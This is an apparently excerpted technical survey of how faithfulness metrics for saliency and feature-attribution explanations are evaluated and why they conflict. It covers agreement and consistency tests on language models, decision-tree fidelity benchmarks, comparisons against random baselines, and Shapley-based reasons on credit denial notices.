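In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) ran grammatical agreement tests and consistency tests on an LSTM, a quasi-recurrent network and a transformer. The explanation methods were gradient times input, integrated gradients and a version of SmoothGrad that also multiplies by the input.

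Their agreement test divides the nouns before a verb into cues, which match the correct verb form in number, and attractors, which do not. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular, so "consultant" is the cue and "parents" the attractor. If the model predicts a singular verb, the explanation passes when the top cue scores higher than the top attractor. If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, the top attractor must score higher than the top cue. The test ignores the scores of all other words.

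Like Yin and Neubig, Ding and Koehn wanted to separate grammatical number from the other factors that affect a language model's choice of word. They replaced the model's final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, with one that only chooses between singular and plural. They trained only this new layer. The explanation covers only the choice of number, but it describes a slightly different model, since the new layer may use information that the old one did not use.

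Input consistency was tested by swapping nouns for similar ones, as in "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and correlating the scores for the two versions. Model consistency was tested by training a smaller network to imitate the original and correlating the two networks' explanations of the same text. These tests rely on the prediction and model assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

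The table gives results for Syneval, a set of template sentences with one cue and one attractor each. Random guessing would pass the agreement test half the time.

| Model and method | Agreement, right predictions | Input consistency, right predictions | Agreement, wrong predictions | Input consistency, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient × input | 0.371 | 0.532 | 0.206 | 0.533 |
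| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.951 | 0.481 | 0.949 | 0.491 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.941 | 0.736 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Transformer, gradient × input | 0.785 | 0.367 | 0.632 | 0.375 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.879 | 0.604 | 0.920 | 0.627 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.786 | 0.521 | 0.940 | 0.480 |

Over all predictions on the LSTM, SmoothGrad passed the agreement test more often than integrated gradients (0.950 against 0.888), but its scores were less consistent. Almost all of its lead on agreement comes from sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb form. Where the LSTM chose the right form, the two methods nearly tie on agreement, so integrated gradients looks like the better choice there because it is more consistent. The tests conflict more sharply on gradient times input, which did worse than chance on agreement but was more consistent than SmoothGrad.

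The tests can disagree like this because they depend on the scores of different words. Suppose the six words of "the consultant that loves the parents" score 0, 3, 4, 0, 0 and 1, and after a swap of nouns they score 0, 3, 0, 4, 0 and 1. The explanation passes the agreement test both times, but the correlation is −0.04 because the score of 4 moved from "that" to "loves". If the scores were instead 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 3 in both sentences, the explanation would fail the agreement test twice, but the correlation would be perfect. Ding and Koehn found real examples of both patterns in the quasi-recurrent network.

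The tests mostly agreed for the transformer. SmoothGrad had the highest overall pass rate on all four datasets and the highest consistency on both consistency tests.

Low model consistency can be misleading. Integrated gradients passed the Syneval agreement test in 80 per cent of cases for the four-layer quasi-recurrent network and in 98 per cent for its three-layer imitator. The correlation between the two networks' explanations was only about 0.3, which counts against the method on the consistency test. But the pass rate could not have risen that much if the explanations had stayed the same.

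Ding and Koehn say that the agreement test measures plausibility and the consistency tests measure faithfulness, and they would trust a method only if it does well on both. On that view, a conflict between the tests is unsurprising. But as in Poerner and colleagues' experiment, the agreement test measures more than plausibility when the model is wrong, and the LSTM was wrong on 40 per cent of the Syneval sentences.

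Passing both tests still doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A program that highlighted whichever noun had the grammatical number the model predicted would pass the Syneval agreement test every time, and its scores would be perfectly consistent whenever the predictions matched, even though it examined nothing inside the network.

### Three methods choose the same wrong noun

One of the test sentences begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave their highest score to "recovery" rather than the subject, "fact". Both nouns are singular, so both count as cues and the explanations pass. They would fail the stricter test of Poerner and colleagues, which accepts only the subject.

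Ding and Koehn suggest that the model may have relied on something other than the subject. If it copied the number of the nearest noun, for example, the explanations are right and the grammatical reference is wrong.

The methods may instead share a fault. All three multiply a gradient by the input, and Yin and Neubig found that ordinary gradient times input usually gives its highest score to the last word, which here is "recovery". Because the three methods are so similar, their agreement adds little evidence. The model may also predict a singular verb by default, in which case no noun decided the answer.

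Changing "fact" to "facts" would show whether the subject could affect the prediction. "Recovery" is harder to test, because "was a" would have to change with it, and "was" is itself a clue to a singular noun.

### Correct explanations that score badly

A valid faithfulness score that needs no reference should be perfect for an explanation known to be correct. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four such scores on decision trees, using two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. One set had black backgrounds and the other had textured ones. The trees had to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape an image contained.

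Each test in these trees uses a single pixel, so the researchers treated the pixels tested along an image's path through the tree as the correct explanation for that image. They weighted each pixel by how much its test reduced impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are.

Two of the four scores are infidelity and region perturbation, which removes regions in order of importance and averages the fall in output, much like comprehensiveness. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of pixels and correlates the fall in output with each group's total score. Faithfulness estimate does the same for one region at a time. The average results were:

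| Score | Value expected for a perfect explanation | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured images to unfamiliar inputs. Blacking out a region leaves a visible patch on these images but may leave no trace on a black background. However, the results for region perturbation were no worse on textured images.

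Their conclusion depends on the explanations being perfect, and the explanations may not be perfect by the standard of these scores. Suppose a tree first tests pixel A and outputs 0 if A is dark. If A is bright, the tree tests pixel B and outputs 0.4 if B is dark and 1 if B is bright. If both pixels are bright, darkening A lowers the output by 1, and darkening B lowers it by 0.6.

Suppose the tree fits its training data exactly, half of the training images have a dark A, and the rest are split equally between a dark and a bright B. If impurity is the variance of the labels, it falls from 0.1675 to 0.09 at the first test and from 0.09 to 0 at the second. A therefore scores 0.0775 and B scores 0.09. This "perfect" explanation puts the pixels in the wrong order for a removal test, and the changes it predicts are much too small. A sound measure of either property should give it a lower score.

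The infidelity figures also point to a problem of scale. The labels in this experiment can't exceed 0.92 in size, and a tree's outputs are averages of labels, so the real changes in output were always small. Yet infidelity for a single textured image reached 48 billion. Errors that large must come from the explanation's scores or from how the software multiplied them by the pixel changes.

The expected value of 1 is doubtful as well. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best possible result of such a removal test depends on the model, though it does not discuss the decision-tree experiment. Its example uses two linear models with four features, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, so both output 1. Removing the features from the largest weight down lowers the first model's output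 by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. Both explanations are exactly right, and no other order would score higher.

On one real dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A region perturbation score of 0.219 could therefore be close to the maximum or far below it. Edin and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1. Rescaling can't change which of two explanations scores higher on a single input, but it can reverse comparisons between models. They found such comparisons in eleven studies from leading venues.

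In a second experiment with decision trees, *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested two scores that measure the average and the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Both gave perfect results for the tree's own explanations, but they also failed to flag explanations that consisted of random noise. This failure is harder to dispute, because we can tell that noise is not a stable explanation without deciding how to weight pixels. The paper adds that such a benchmark can only rule out bad scores, since a score that passes might still fail on a more complex model.

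More recently, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have turned to building references by intervention. They use synthetic data with parts that researchers can remove cleanly, such as the wings of a drawn bird, and define a part's true importance as the fall in the model's output when that part is missing. Occlusion measures importance in the same way but removes parts less cleanly. Their replacement for removal scores is therefore also a removal test, and it favours occlusion.

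### Beating random numbers

Removal tests also conflict with one another. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the example of a review that reads "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked four explanations of a classifier's prediction by sufficiency, and also by the share of words they had to delete, from the highest-scored down, before the label changed:

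| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by share of words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

To decide which scores to trust, they measured each score's diagnosticity on pairs of explanations, one from a real method and the other made of random numbers. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset. Two of the six scores correlate the words' importance with the model's probabilities, one while deleting words and the other while adding them. On average, the scores preferred the real explanation in these percentages of pairs:

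| Score | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Correlation while adding words | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation while deleting words | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little computation. Each needs at most five extra runs of the model per text, while the two correlations need one run per word.

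Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so the low figures in the last row are partly due to ties. The same is true of the edit test's zeros when Zaman and Srivastava extended this design to written explanations.

Beating random numbers is a weak standard because developers need to choose between real methods. Sufficiency and the share of deleted words both scored real explanations above random ones well over half the time, but they ranked LIME and occlusion in opposite orders for the police film. A score could even meet this standard without running the model. On film reviews, checking whether words like "amazingly" outrank words like "the" would probably score LIME above random numbers, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

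The design also assumes that the real explanation is always the more faithful of the pair. But the real methods included the mean of the gradient, which did badly in Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words. If the real explanation were better in only 80 per cent of pairs, a flawless metric would score 80 per cent, and comprehensiveness, at 77 per cent, would be nearly perfect. Chan and colleagues prove that such mistaken pairs do little harm if they are rare, but don't measure how common they are. For future work, they suggest taking the correct explanation from a linear regression.

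*F-Fidelity* (2024) sets a stricter standard. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method and checks whether a score ranks the less noisy versions higher. This tests whether the score can detect differences in quality, but only if the original explanations were good enough for noise to make them worse.

### Conflicts in an exact calculation

None of the conflicts so far rules out the possibility that better measurements would agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega, 2026) contains an example with nothing to estimate. A model has four features, all present, and outputs 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The output when only two features remain is:

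| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Three explanations compete. Infidelity compares their scores with the effects of removing one feature at a time, and the other two measures use each explanation's top two features:

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
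|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

In the last row, keeping only features 3 and 4 leaves an output of 6, so sufficiency is 20 − 6 = 14. Removing them leaves features 1 and 2, which give an output of 1, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 1 = 19. Each measure ranks a different explanation first. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank the second and third explanations in opposite order.

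The cause is the same as with the two "greats". Removing feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because either feature alone produces most of the pair's effect. Infidelity does not detect this overlap here because it removes only one feature at a time.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot conflict on a linear model. If the marked features contribute a total of c to an output of 20 and the baseline output is 0, removing them lowers the output by c and keeping only them lowers it by 20 − c. The explanation with the higher comprehensiveness score therefore always has the lower sufficiency score, and for sufficiency lower is better. Agreement between the two measures on a linear model is no evidence that they will agree on a neural network.

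Shanklin and colleagues describe each measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, because an explanation can't be accurate until someone decides what it means. For example, a list of marked words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They say people have to justify the choice by how they will use the explanation.

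### Reasons for refusing credit

One test case comes from American lending law. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference between their model scores among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares.

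The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the reference profile should be an applicant who only just qualified. The official guidance on the law gives a similar example, using applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

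The purpose is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently:

| Factor | Shapley value | Effect of correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
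| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But if the record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either listed item, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that record.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it would leave out both factors whenever either one alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to handle interactions between factors and ask lenders to publish and defend their choice.

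That rule would be useful, but when several measures are defensible, a lender can compare the explanations first and then defend the measure that favours the most convenient explanation. Choosing the measure before seeing any explanations would make this harder.

### Bad measures or different questions?

Two tests can disagree because one is a bad measure, which researchers should repair or abandon. They can also disagree because they measure different properties, in which case both can be sound and a user has to decide which property matters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found evidence of both causes in the scores it examined for image explanations. The scores varied a lot and were sensitive to implementation details, which suggests bad measurement, and they did not measure the same underlying notion of fidelity.

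The four-feature model is the clearest case of tests addressing different questions, because they conflict even though every number is exact. The LSTM results also fit this explanation, since one test compares two nouns and the other compares all the words. Some reversals need neither explanation. For example, LIMSSE is probably more faithful on hybrid documents than on grammatical agreement because its samples are short.

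The stability score that rated noise as a stable explanation is flawed for any purpose, because no reasonable user wants that result. The same is true of a score that changes a lot with an arbitrary software detail. The decision-tree results for the other four scores are less clear, because a wrong reference and a wrong assumption about what counts as a perfect score could account for much of the shortfall.

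There is often too little information to tell why two tests disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two pass-or-fail tests of written explanations disagreed on an average of 48 per cent of the cases in one dataset, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. Both tests could be sound but measure unrelated properties, or at least one could be mostly noise. Running each test again on the same explanations would help, because a test whose results often change can't be a good measure of anything.

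The argument for different questions also has a limit. Shanklin and colleagues consider only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, so their measures share a standard of accuracy. None can distinguish the two decision trees that check for "great" and "superb" in different orders, so someone who wants an explanation to list a tree's steps will reject all of these measures, whatever the explanation is for.
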